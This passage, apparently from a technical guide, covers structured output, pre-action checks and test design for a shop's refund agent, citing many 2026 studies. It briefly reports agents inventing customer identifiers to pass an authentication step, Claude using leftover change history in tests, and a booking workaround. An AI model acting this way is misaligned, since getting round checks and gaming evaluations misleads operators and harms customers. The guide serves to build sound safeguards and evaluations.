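Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested somewhat larger models, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that enforcing the schema had little effect on the accuracy of tool calls. Verma used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which compares a model's call with the expected function and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and their accuracy stayed at 55.5% and 54.5%. On Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised validity from 84.5% to 100%, but accuracy only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma attributes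 the gain to calls that had been right in substance but malformed.

Some of the BFCL requests had no suitable function, so the right response was to make no call. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79% and Mistral-7B in only 46%. The refund for the cat's lamp is the same kind of mistake as the remaining cases, where the model made a call when it should have made none.

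*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models of undisclosed size, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on harder schemas. The models had to extract data from 35 PDF documents into schemas with 12 to 369 fields. When the schema was only in the prompt, 51% of the outputs were valid, compared with 37% in the providers' structured-output modes, which use constrained decoding.

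Most of that fall came from one schema, for résumés. Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema language and limits schema complexity, and all three rejected the résumé schema outright. On other schemas, accuracy fell in some cases and rose in others: GPT-5's fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements, while GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2% to 51.0% on research papers. No model produced a valid object for the 369-field schema in either mode.

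A schema rejection is visible unless the software hides it. In a test of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), the providers rejected 245 requests because of the schema, more than half of them for exceeding size or compilation limits. The test script then retried each rejected request in a plain JSON mode that doesn't enforce the schema. This fallback is sensible in a benchmark, but in the shop's software it would remove the guarantee that outputs match the schema without anyone noticing. The shop therefore needs to validate every object, even when it uses constrained decoding.

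| Experiment | Model | Valid, without → with enforcement | Right content, without → with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan, 14 tasks | Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 78.6% → 100% | 77.1% → 98.6% |
| Ray, calendar | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100% → 100% | 91.5% → 48.0% |
| Verma, tool calls | Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% |
| Verma, tool calls | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% |
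| Ferguson and colleagues, documents | Six commercial models | 51% → 37% | 4.6% → 3.0% |

The last row is so low because invalid outputs score zero and the 369-field schema accounts for most of the fields.

### Why the results disagree

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. On six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by 1.6. Verma found nearly the reverse on school arithmetic. Asking for JSON helped two models and lowered the third's accuracy by 3.4 points, while the mask lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. Verma's conclusion depends heavily on the Llama result, so the average in *The Format Tax*, which covers more models and tasks, is the better guide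 to what is typical. The Llama result is still a reason to test the particular model being used.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in an unreadable format as wrong, so repairing the format raises measured accuracy. Lee and colleagues recovered the answer from malformed text where they could. By their scoring, the mask raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Their method better shows whether the model's reasoning suffers. Nguyen and colleagues' method is closer to the shop's situation, since a payment tool can't process a refund in a format it can't read.

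A model's training also affects whether constrained decoding helps. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, often gain from it. Instruction-tuned models, which agents normally use, often do worse with it on text-generation tasks.

The most important difference is probably where the model does its reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues' proof takes the reasoning as given and assumes the mask applies only to the answer. If the mask also covers the reasoning, or the schema leaves no room for any, the model reasons differently or not at all, and the proof no longer applies.

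### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Developers can avoid much of the problem by letting the model work out its answer in ordinary text and enforcing the format only at the end. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the mask applies only after that token.

Lee and colleagues tested using one call to solve the problem and a second to put the answer into the required format. This was significantly more accurate than a single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two, but it used roughly twice as many tokens. Turning on a model's thinking mode, in which it reasons in a hidden scratchpad before answering, improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 comparisons and reduced it in 11. In a small study by Ray with four models, reasoning before formatting gave 40.7% correct answers, compared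 with 26.8% for a schema that held only the answer.

Some providers let developers force the model to call a function, and *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that models then tend to write the arguments without reasoning first. The shop should leave that setting off for its refund tool so that the agent can reason before calling it, or decide that no refund is due. The shop can also put the reason before the amount in the schema, as in the object above, because the model writes the fields in order and can use the reason when writing the amount.

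The parser still needs to handle empty answers. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) notes that if a model uses up its token budget while reasoning, its answer is empty because the mask never takes effect.

### The largest models

No 2026 study seems to have tested the current flagship models on the same prompts with and without a mask. *ExtractBench* comes closest, but the providers of the models it tested have since released newer ones. Lee and colleagues tested three recent small commercial models, claude-haiku-4.5, grok-4.1-fast and gpt-5.4-nano, and found almost no loss from JSON, with or without enforcement. When they forced gpt-5.4-nano to use XML, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points. They suspect that its training had concentrated on JSON. The *structured output benchmark* from Interfaze, an AI vendor, reports that enforcing the schema barely changes how many values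 are right, but it doesn't show whether this holds for any particular flagship.

Strong models still produce output that is valid but wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all the models could write valid JSON, but the best one got only 83.0% of values right when the source was text. On the leaderboard in Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)*, 99.3% of GPT-5.4's outputs were valid JSON and 79.8% of its values were right, but only 46.9% of its records had every value right. A refund with six fields is easier than these records, but if each field were right 98% of the time and the errors were independent, only about 89% of refunds would be right in every field.

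## Checking an action just before it runs

The $42 refund for the cracked lamp can be correct when the agent writes it and wrong when the shop pays it. If a colleague has refunded the same lamp since the agent read the order record, the call still passes its schema and matches the price list, and the customer gets her money twice. A pre-action check can catch this because it compares the proposed action with the current state of the shop's systems:

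1. Hold. The software receives the refund call and doesn't run it yet.
2. Inspect. It reads the order again, including any refunds already made on it, and compares the result with the call.
3. Decide. It admits the action, refuses it, or abstains because it has too little evidence either way.
4. Follow through. It sends an admitted refund to the payment provider. It returns a refused one to the agent with a reason, or passes the ticket to a member of staff.

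The software should lock the order from step 2 until the payment is complete, or the colleague's refund could still slip in between.

When the check abstains, the refund still either goes out or doesn't, so the shop has to decide beforehand which should happen. Althoubi describes this choice as a trade-off between applicability and safety. Applicability is the share of all actions that the check admits and that have the right effect. Safety is the share of admitted actions that don't fail silently. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them wrong in ways that raise no error, and the check admits 80 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. The check lowers applicability from 90% to 80% and raises safety from 90% to about 98%. A check that refused every action would let no errors through, but the agent would get nothing done.

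### Checking commands with code

The checks that need the least computation are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code gives the same verdict every time on the same data. Althoubi tested them on shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to run programs. The test set has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 are valid examples from a public collection. Althoubi made the rest by altering valid commands, producing 1,986 for each of four faults: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, a long option the program doesn't have (such as a misspelt `--colour`), and a short option it doesn't have (such as `-q`).

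The verifier uses the shell's own parser to read the command without running it, checks whether the program is installed, and compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. Once it has stored that list, a check takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
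| The same, plus long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| The same, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All options, abstaining on ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All the false alarms came from real options that the verifier failed to find in the help text. The syntax check can't raise false alarms of this kind, because it uses the parser that would reject the command anyway. The program look-up is nearly as reliable, though it can miss user-defined shortcuts.

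We can't infer much about real agents from the 50%. Half the invalid commands had one of those two faults because Althoubi made equal numbers of each kind, and the same parser and look-up had confirmed that they were invalid. Abstaining looks harmless because no invalid command contained the ambiguous type of option, so the test couldn't show what abstaining lets through. Althoubi also ran the verifier on 42 commands that a Claude model had written, but all 42 were valid, so they don't show how many real mistakes it would catch. Four fifths of the test commands were invalid. If an agent rarely errs, its operator should expect most option alarms to be false, for the same reason that most of a live grader's flags are.

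The division between exact and approximate checks is still useful. Althoubi proposes blocking a command that fails the syntax or program check, but only warning about a doubtful option. When an agent runs unattended, no person reads that warning, so it helps only if the agent acts on it.

### The form of the action

The format in which an agent has to express an action can make a wrong action easy to refuse or almost impossible to refuse. Althoubi showed this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi first constructed the correct final file, then wrote the edit in several forms. Althoubi then made small changes to the original file, such as adding a line near the top or changing the indentation, to simulate someone working on it after the agent had read it. Because the correct result was fixed in advance, code could count the edits that were applied in the wrong place without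 raising an error.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Wrong place, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |

An edit that locates code by line number goes ahead even if the lines have shifted, because the software has nothing to compare. An edit that quotes the code it replaces fails when the quotation no longer matches, so the agent can read the file again and retry. Naming a function instead of quoting it is also risky. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of such edits changed a different function with the same name.

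Approximate matching seems the best compromise for edits that change one place in a file. When an edit changes two places, each quotation is shorter, and the rate of silent errors rises from 2.3% to 39.3%. Althoubi's tool accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quotation and 20 percentage points more similar than the next-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it correctly applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for plain approximate matching. This stricter rule makes sense if nobody will check the file later, but not if a thorough test suite will be run on it.

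The shop can apply the same idea to refunds. A call that says "refund item 2 of order 3107" resembles a line number, because a change to the order can turn item 2 into something else. The shop could require the agent to include what it believes about the order:

```
{
  "order": 3107,
  "item": "lamp",
  "amount": 42,
  "expected_unit_price": 42,
  "expected_refunded_so_far": 0
}
```

If the colleague has already refunded the lamp, the record contains 42 instead of the 0 the agent expected, and the software refuses the call. A deletion tool might have exposed the PocketOS agent's mistake before the deletion if it had made the agent state which environment it was working in and checked that against the actual environment.

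### Preconditions and postconditions

A tool's designer can write such requirements as a contract, with preconditions that must hold before the tool runs and postconditions that must hold afterwards. For the refund tool, one precondition is that the lamp hasn't already been refunded, and one postcondition is that the order's refund total has risen by exactly $42. The notation {P} t {Q}, from a 1960s method for proving programs correct called Hoare logic, means that if P is true and tool t runs, Q should be true when it finishes.

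*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each of an agent's tools a contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition. The software keeps a record of verified facts and skips any tool whose precondition those facts don't satisfy. It runs the chosen tool and tests the result against the postcondition. If the result passes, the software adds it to the record. Otherwise, it discards the result and tries another tool.

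These checks work well for a weather report. In one example, the question is about the weather in New York, and the precondition is that a location is known. The first weather service returns 72 degrees and sunny, but the postcondition also requires humidity, so the software rejects the answer and queries a second service, which supplies the temperature, conditions and humidity.

Trying a second provider when a postcondition fails would be dangerous for refunds. Suppose the first payment provider pays the customer $42 but leaves a required field out of its receipt. The postcondition fails, the software discards the receipt and tries a second provider, and the customer receives $84, although the record of verified facts contains only one refund. The postcondition kept the incomplete receipt out of the agent's record, but it ran too late to stop the first payment.

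Liu and colleagues report that contracts rejected 29.4% of tool calls on a set of realistic tool-use tasks. Preconditions rejected 17.6% of calls before the tool ran, and postconditions rejected 11.8% afterwards. Only the calls rejected by preconditions were prevented from taking effect, but postconditions contributed more to finishing tasks. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2% without postconditions. Many of the postcondition rejections concerned empty search results, where the agent would otherwise have continued as if it had found something.

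A postcondition can prevent an effect if the tool's changes stay provisional until the test is over. A database can make a change inside a transaction, test the result, and then either commit it or roll it back. Other tools offer a dry run, which reports what an action would do without doing it. If a dry run of the PocketOS deletion had listed everything on the storage volume, the list would have included the backups, but a person or program would still have had to read it. Payments and emails usually have no provisional stage once they leave the shop, so the shop has to check all its conditions before sending them.

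Contracts have to test a call's arguments as well as the tool. In Liu and colleagues' published procedure, the software tests the precondition before the arguments exist. In a refund, the arguments are the amount and the order number, and these most need testing.

### Looking for evidence against an action

Contracts work for conditions that somebody thought of in advance, while a model can look for problems that nobody listed. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. The agent correctly confirms the amount of the bill and the guest list on the invitation. But one guest cancelled by message, so the agent is about to charge someone who wasn't there.

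Their method, BlackSwan, has the model argue against its own action before any action that changes something. With invented figures, suppose that the bill was $120 and the invitation lists the user and three friends:

1. Expect. The model states what the action should achieve: each of the three friends receives a request for $30, a quarter of the bill.
2. Suspect. It lists up to five specific ways in which that could turn out wrong, each tied to a part of the proposed code. One is that somebody on the invitation didn't come.
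3. Test. It investigates each suspicion with probes that can only read, such as a search of the user's messages. The search finds the cancellation, so the software withholds the action, and the agent drafts a new one with two requests for $40.

The model must write down what might be wrong with an action before it looks for evidence. Otherwise it tends to raise only doubts that it can easily dismiss. Oh and colleagues tested this by giving the same model different instructions. It solved 81.6% of tasks when it wrote down its suspicions first and then looked for evidence against the action. Without the written list, it solved 72.7% when looking for evidence against the action and 72.6% when looking for evidence in favour. Asking the model to be critical therefore made a difference only when it had to write down its suspicions first.

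The main test used AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday applications such as messaging and payments. On its 417 harder tasks, the model Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking mode on, solved 58.4% without verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The strongest competitor, ACCORD, looks for evidence that an action's requirements are met. Its developers had reported 69.8%, but Oh and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description because no code was available, and their version reached 63.5%. ACCORD's exact score is therefore uncertain, but BlackSwan scored well above both figures.

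On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the same agent without verification, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. On the fourth, GLM-5.3-Flash, which already solved 77.5% of the harder tasks, the gain was only six percentage points, so an operator with a strong agent will probably gain less for the money. Verification can also make an agent worse. Adding ACCORD to a model with 4 billion parameters reduced its success rate on AppWorld's normal tasks from 23.2% to 14.9%.

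### Turning a policy into questions

BlackSwan has the model come up with its doubts from scratch for every action. A company with a written policy can prepare most of them in advance, and *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that does this. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into yes/no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and code for anything that needs arithmetic or dates. When the agent proposes a change to a record, the code checks the data, and a separate decision model uses the conversation to answer the questions. The decision model returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

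This could catch the refund for the lamp that the cat broke. One of the prepared questions would be whether the customer says the item arrived damaged. If the decision model were confident enough that she doesn't say so, the software would block the refund.

JevAct did best on simulated telephone support in τ²-bench, where agents often give up and transfer the customer too early. It therefore also checks transfers for troubleshooting steps the agent has skipped. All eight models tested there became more reliable with JevAct. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three of its runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, while the share for the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 74.6% to 82.5%.

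On airline bookings, where JevAct checked changes to records but not hand-offs, four of six models improved by the same measure and two got worse. That test had only 50 tasks, so a single task moves a score by two points. The telephone result is also uncertain, because the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. The measured change was then −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4). An operator can't assume that real customers will behave more like the first simulated customer than the second.

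*Think Before You Act* also separates the parts of the system, using GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, with one run of each:

| What happened before each change to a record | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% |
| Software sent every change back once, unexamined | 50.0% |
| Decision model's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |

Most of the benefit came from the code, which is also the cheapest part. The second row is a placebo. Every trial of a pre-action check should include one, because an agent that has to think again may improve even if the objection was wrong. GPT-4.1 gained nothing from the placebo, but sending back every change, or a random selection, helped gpt-oss-120b as much as the full check did.

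### Errors that get through

None of these checks establishes that the agent intended the right thing. Althoubi acknowledges this about the deterministic checks, which test whether an action is valid and unambiguous, because a valid command can still do harm. JevAct comes closer to checking intention but still misses many errors. Of 260 labelled airline changes, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those passed all the prepared questions because the questions covered the airline's policy and not the customer's request. For example, an agent can follow the policy and still change the wrong one of two eligible bookings.

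Mistakes can also occur when the rules are written. On one benchmark covered by Dantas and colleagues, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Up to 96.1% of the translations were well formed, but the best model got the meaning right in only 34.2%. If a rule is wrong, code will enforce it as written and report no violation. A shop that has a model write its refund rules therefore needs a person to read them, as well as test cases that each rule should refuse.

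Checking actions before they run can't catch an action the agent never proposes. If the agent refunds the lamp but doesn't tell the customer, checking the refund won't reveal the omission. Such omissions were the most common error for every agent that Oh and colleagues examined. BlackSwan handles some of them by treating the end of the task as an action and checking what remains undone. It still left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD.

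Like a live grader, the checker may share the agent's mistake. In BlackSwan, one model writes the action, the suspicions and the verdicts, so if it takes "attendees" to mean everyone invited, its suspicions may never include the possibility that a guest stayed at home. A separate model helps only if it reads the evidence differently or has more of it. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to judge each action before it runs. To label the training examples, they gave the labelling model the correct sequence of actions where they had it, because the information available at a given step often isn't enough to decide whether the action is right. The trained critic doesn't get that sequence. Adding the critic to an agent with 8 billion parameters raised single-run success from 9.5% to 20.5% on airline tasks and from 30.6% to 38.9% on telephone support. Success fell from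 37.5% to 32.5% on remote medical appointments and hardly changed on retail, the domain they had trained the critic on. Two of these tests had 20 tasks or fewer, so the exact differences mean little, but the results give no reason to assume that adding a critic always helps.

Both BlackSwan and JevAct eventually let doubtful actions run. BlackSwan blocks an action only if a probe confirms a suspicion, so an unresolved suspicion doesn't stop it. After three redrafts, the last draft runs even if a probe has just found a fault in it. JevAct allows two revisions of a change to a record, then lets the next proposal through unchecked. This makes sense in a benchmark, where a blocked task counts as a failure anyway. A shop whose agent issues refunds should instead block the refund and pass the ticket to a member of staff when the attempts run out.

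These methods are built for agents that make mistakes, and Althoubi explicitly excludes agents that try to defeat the check. The distinction isn't sharp, because an agent can get around a check without planning to deceive anyone. Dantas and colleagues explain that in their customer-service study, where few tasks ended well despite the safeguards, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past an authentication step that had blocked them. An agent that keeps trying until something works will find gaps in a check by accident, and it learns a little more about what to try from each refusal message. The study used two fairly small open models, so stronger models may do this more or less often. The shop can limit the number of attempts and make sure the agent can reach the payment provider only through the checked tool.

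### What a false refusal costs

A false refusal stops an action that was right. How much harm this does depends on what happens next, as JevAct's hand-off check shows. In a replay of 609 telephone hand-offs, the check caught 319 of the 533 repairs that the agent still needed to make, but it also called for 193 of 245 unnecessary ones. Reliability still rose in the main tests, presumably because an unnecessary repair only means some extra troubleshooting for the customer. The researchers turned the check off for airline tasks after it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that had otherwise gone well.

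The shop can put a price on this. Let *p*, *c* and *f* again be the shares of refunds that are wrong, of wrong ones caught and of right ones refused. If a wrong refund costs *L*, a review costs *R*, and the reviewer always decides correctly, the check pays for itself when

*pcL* > (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)*R*.

For *c* and *f*, the shop could start with the results from the 260 labelled airline changes, where the decision model's questions caught 32 of the 101 wrong changes (32%) and refused 2 of the 159 right ones (1.3%). With the earlier figures of 1,000 refunds a week, 3% of them wrong at $40 each, and $1.50 for a three-minute review, the check would prevent about $384 of losses a week for about $33 of staff time. If it refused 10% of the right refunds instead, the reviews would cost about $160, and at about 25% they would cost as much as the losses they prevented.

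The false refusal rate comes from airline changes, which may differ from refunds, and two false refusals are too few to estimate it precisely, so the shop has to measure its own rate. It can run the check on past refunds that it knows were right or wrong, or have the check record its verdicts for a few weeks without blocking anything. The calculation also leaves out the customers who were owed $42 and had to wait for it, so the shop should count how many tickets end correctly and on time, not only how many bad refunds the check stopped.

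## Building the test cases, the test environment and the graders

The shop needs tickets whose right answers it already knows to measure how often its agent makes mistakes, or how often a check refuses a good refund. It also needs a test environment where the agent can handle those tickets without paying out real money, and graders that compare what the agent did with what it should have done. A fault in any of these changes the score, and the shop can't tell from the score alone whether the test or the agent is at fault.

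### Choosing and writing the cases

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases taken from real failures. That is enough early in development because each change to the agent tends to have a large effect at that stage. The shop can find its first cases among complaints, refunds that staff had to correct, and the tickets its developers already test by hand before a release. Complaints alone would give it a one-sided set, because customers who got too much money don't write in. Arize, a vendor of monitoring tools, based *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* on a talk by Anthropic's Marius Buleandra. It suggests having a cheap model go through the transcripts nobody has read and pick out the unusual ones.

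The shop can then build each case in six steps:

1. Copy a real ticket and take out the customer's personal details.
2. Write down the records the agent will find, such as the order and any earlier refunds.
3. Write down the expected outcome, including what must stay unchanged.
4. Give the ticket, the records and the policy to two experienced members of staff, who decide separately what should happen. If they disagree, reword the ticket or settle the policy.
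5. Write a reference solution, which is a set of actions that produces the expected outcome, and run the graders on it. If it fails, either the case or a grader is broken.
6. Run the graders on a few wrong solutions too. If one passes, a grader is too lenient.

The lamp ticket would fail step 4 as the customer wrote it, because a $42 refund, a replacement and a full return are all defensible. Adding a sentence that says she is keeping the good lamp and wants her money back for the other leaves the $42 refund as the only correct outcome. The agent must also be able to find out everything the graders test for. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one particular location.

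These are three cases for the refund agent:

| | Cracked on arrival | Broken by the cat | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | "One of my two lamps arrived with a cracked base. I'm keeping the good one. Please refund the other." Photo attached. | "My cat knocked my new lamp off a table and cracked the base. Do you sell spare bases?" | "My floor lamp arrived in pieces. I'd like my money back." Photo attached. |
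| Records at the start | Order 3107: two lamps at $42, delivered three days ago, nothing refunded | Order 3112: one lamp at $42, delivered last week, nothing refunded. Catalogue: spare base, $9, in stock | Order 3120: one floor lamp at $142, delivered yesterday, nothing refunded |
| Policy | The shop refunds the price of items damaged in transit | The shop doesn't refund accidents after delivery | Staff decide on refunds over $100 |
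| Expected outcome | One refund of $42 on order 3107; ticket closed | No refund; ticket closed | No refund of any size; ticket in the staff queue with the order number and reason |
| The reply must | Give the amount as $42 | Offer the base at $9 and not offer a refund | Say that a member of staff will decide, without promising the money |
| Reference solution | Look up the order, refund $42, reply, close the ticket | Look up the order and the catalogue, reply, close the ticket | Look up the order, pass the ticket to staff, reply |
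| Wrong solutions that must fail | A refund of $84; no refund, but a reply that claims one | A refund of $42 | A refund of $100; one of $100 and another of $42 |

In all three cases, no other order, refund or ticket may change.

The agent should pay nothing in two of the three cases. If 36 of the shop's 40 cases called for a refund, an agent that refunded every customer the right price without reading the complaint would pass 90% of them. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search. Testing an agent only on questions that need a search can make it search for almost everything.

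Refusal cases also affect how safe an agent looks. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran two GPT-4.1 models on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The agents changed a record when they should have left it alone in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8% of retail runs. Im thinks this is probably because few of the retail tasks call for a refusal. Testing the same agents only on retail tasks would have revealed almost none of these errors.

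### The test environment

The shop should test the whole system it plans to run, with the same model, instructions, tools and run-time checks. The checks can introduce faults, and if the shop tested with them off, customers would be the first to run into those faults. In Im's experiment, a model examined each change before it ran, which didn't significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes. In one group of retail runs, 17 that had succeeded without any checks failed with all of them on, while only 4 changed from failure to success. That difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the transcripts of two runs showed a fault that could cause it. The checking model received a shortened version of the conversation. In one run, the software cut a record off at 800 characters, and the order's status came at character 950, so the model kept refusing a valid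 change because it couldn't confirm the status.

The log should include actions that a check blocked as well as actions that ran. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of $142 for the floor lamp, the software blocks it, and the ticket goes to staff. The case passes because this is the expected outcome. The shop still wants to know that the agent proposed the wrong refund, because a later change to the check could let the mistake through.

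Each trial needs a clean start. If the agent refunds the cracked lamp in one trial and the software doesn't restore the order, the agent in the next trial finds the lamp already refunded, correctly declines to pay again, and fails. Leftover data can also raise the score. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the change history from earlier trials. Trials that share a limited resource such as memory may fail together, which makes one infrastructure fault look like several mistakes by the agent.

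The test environment should simulate the tools' effects. Its refund tool writes to a ledger of pretend payments, and its email tool delivers to a mailbox that only the graders read. These stand-ins have to return the same fields and errors as the real tools, including awkward errors such as a connection that times out just after a payment goes through. Building such an environment takes work. Buleandra described a startup that was building an agent to repair computer infrastructure and wanted to know whether there was a shortcut to a test environment. The environment required a simulated cluster of machines, realistic data and faults to fill it, and a way to rewind the whole thing. The shop also needs a simulated customer, usually a second language model, for tickets that take several messages. The choice of model can affect the results, as it did in the telephone tests of JevAct.

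In 2026, AI laboratories reported test runs that had reached real systems because the test environment was misconfigured. The shop can limit the damage from such a mistake by keeping the live payment key out of the test environment, so that a wrong setting causes an error instead of a payment.

The agent shouldn't be able to find the answers. In an example from Anthropic's training material for developers, a coding agent at an insurer has to add logging to a page that shows the status of a claim. The test software checks out the code as it stood before a person did the same task, deletes the test files from that copy, and limits which folders the agent may change. It then applies five checks: the existing tests pass, the code meets the style rules, the agent removed no line from an existing test, the logs contain no field marked as personal data, and the logs don't contain the page's whole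 response.

Two of those checks are needed even though they look redundant. If somebody shortens the agent's instructions and drops the line against logging whole responses, the agent logs everything, including a free-text field that contains a customer's name and phone number. The check for marked fields still passes because no field in the response is marked, so only the last check catches the customer's details.

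### Code, model and human graders

Code is the natural choice for grading records. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes how τ²-bench grades airline reservations. Software replays the expected actions on a fresh copy of the database, then compares the result with the database the agent left. To pass, the agent must also have told the customer every fact the case requires. Such a grader costs little to run and returns the same verdict every time, but it can reject a good result that the case writer didn't expect. In Im's study, it rejected 9 of the 55 runs that two people had judged entirely correct.

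Code is bad at grading what a reply means. For example, the reply about the floor lamp mustn't promise a refund, but a list of forbidden phrases won't cover every way of promising one. A model grader can identify "we'll get your $142 back to you as soon as my colleague signs off" as a promise. It costs more than code, may grade the same reply differently from one call to the next, and needs to be calibrated against human grades.

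People are the usual source of ground truth for wording and policy, but they are slow and expensive and don't always agree. Im and a colleague read the same policy document and agreed on whether the agent had complied with it in only 65% of 120 runs. After they met to settle the criterion, they agreed in 74%, but Cohen's kappa was still only 0.31 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web-agent runs that human annotators had counted as successes and rejected eight. In one of these, the agent was supposed to choose the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a mobile screenshot.

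Anthropic prefers to grade with code where possible, use models where code won't work, and use people sparingly for validation. In the floor lamp case, code would check that no refund exists and that the ticket is in the staff queue, a model would judge whether the reply makes a promise, and a person would label enough replies to measure how often the model is right.

### Grading the outcome or the path

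Agents often find valid approaches that the case writer didn't expect, so Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. A grader that required the order look-up to come before the policy look-up would fail good runs that did them in reverse.

But the final records can leave out things the shop cares about. If an agent refunds $84, notices the mistake, and reverses half of it, the total is still right. An agent can also open three other customers' orders along the way without changing any records. The shop can catch both problems by grading the full list of tool calls against a few rules, without prescribing the exact steps. For example, the rules could require the agent to verify the customer's identity before it pays, make only one payment, and read only this customer's orders.

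People sometimes disagree about whether an agent's way of reaching a result is allowed. *Soteria* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which an agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full credit because the final database matched the expected one. *Soteria* classes the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But the benchmark compares entire databases, so its expected actions may well have included the upgrade, which would mean its designers read the policy differently. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.5 found its loophole in the flight-booking task, the test failed a solution that Anthropic's engineers preferred. Better graders wouldn't resolve either dispute, because the airline has to decide whether it accepts the workaround and the case writer has to put that decision into the test case.

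### How reliable model graders are

Im's main experiment tested a common arrangement in which a model reads the transcript and decides whether the agent did well, without seeing the expected result or the company's policy. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, judged 2,160 runs. It gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of them but agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the comparison.

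In 11 of the 120 runs that Im and the colleague labelled, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, much like the refund for the cat's lamp. Im ran several models on the full transcripts of the 120 runs:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
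| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Code: did a change occur when the case expected one, and only then? | 0 | 2 |
| Code: full database comparison | 0 | 9 |

The policy document hardly affected the weaker models, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol mark most of the good runs as failures. A one-line code check passed none of the forbidden changes and failed only two good runs. No model matched that combination, but the check used ground truth about whether the case called for a change, which the models didn't have. It also can't detect a wrong amount, so it would pass the $84 refund. Eleven forbidden changes are too few for precise rates, and both annotators work for the same organisation. Still, these graders seem to be misled by polite transcripts in which the agent does what the customer asked.

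Model graders have done much better when they were given more information. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents' steps using criteria written for each task. Across 200 scores, its kappa with human experts was 0.85, close to the experts' agreement with each other (0.87). *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its grader notes on each part of the expected result and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. These results don't contradict Im's, because the graders had been told what a good result looks like. A team that writes its own test cases can give its graders the same kind of information.

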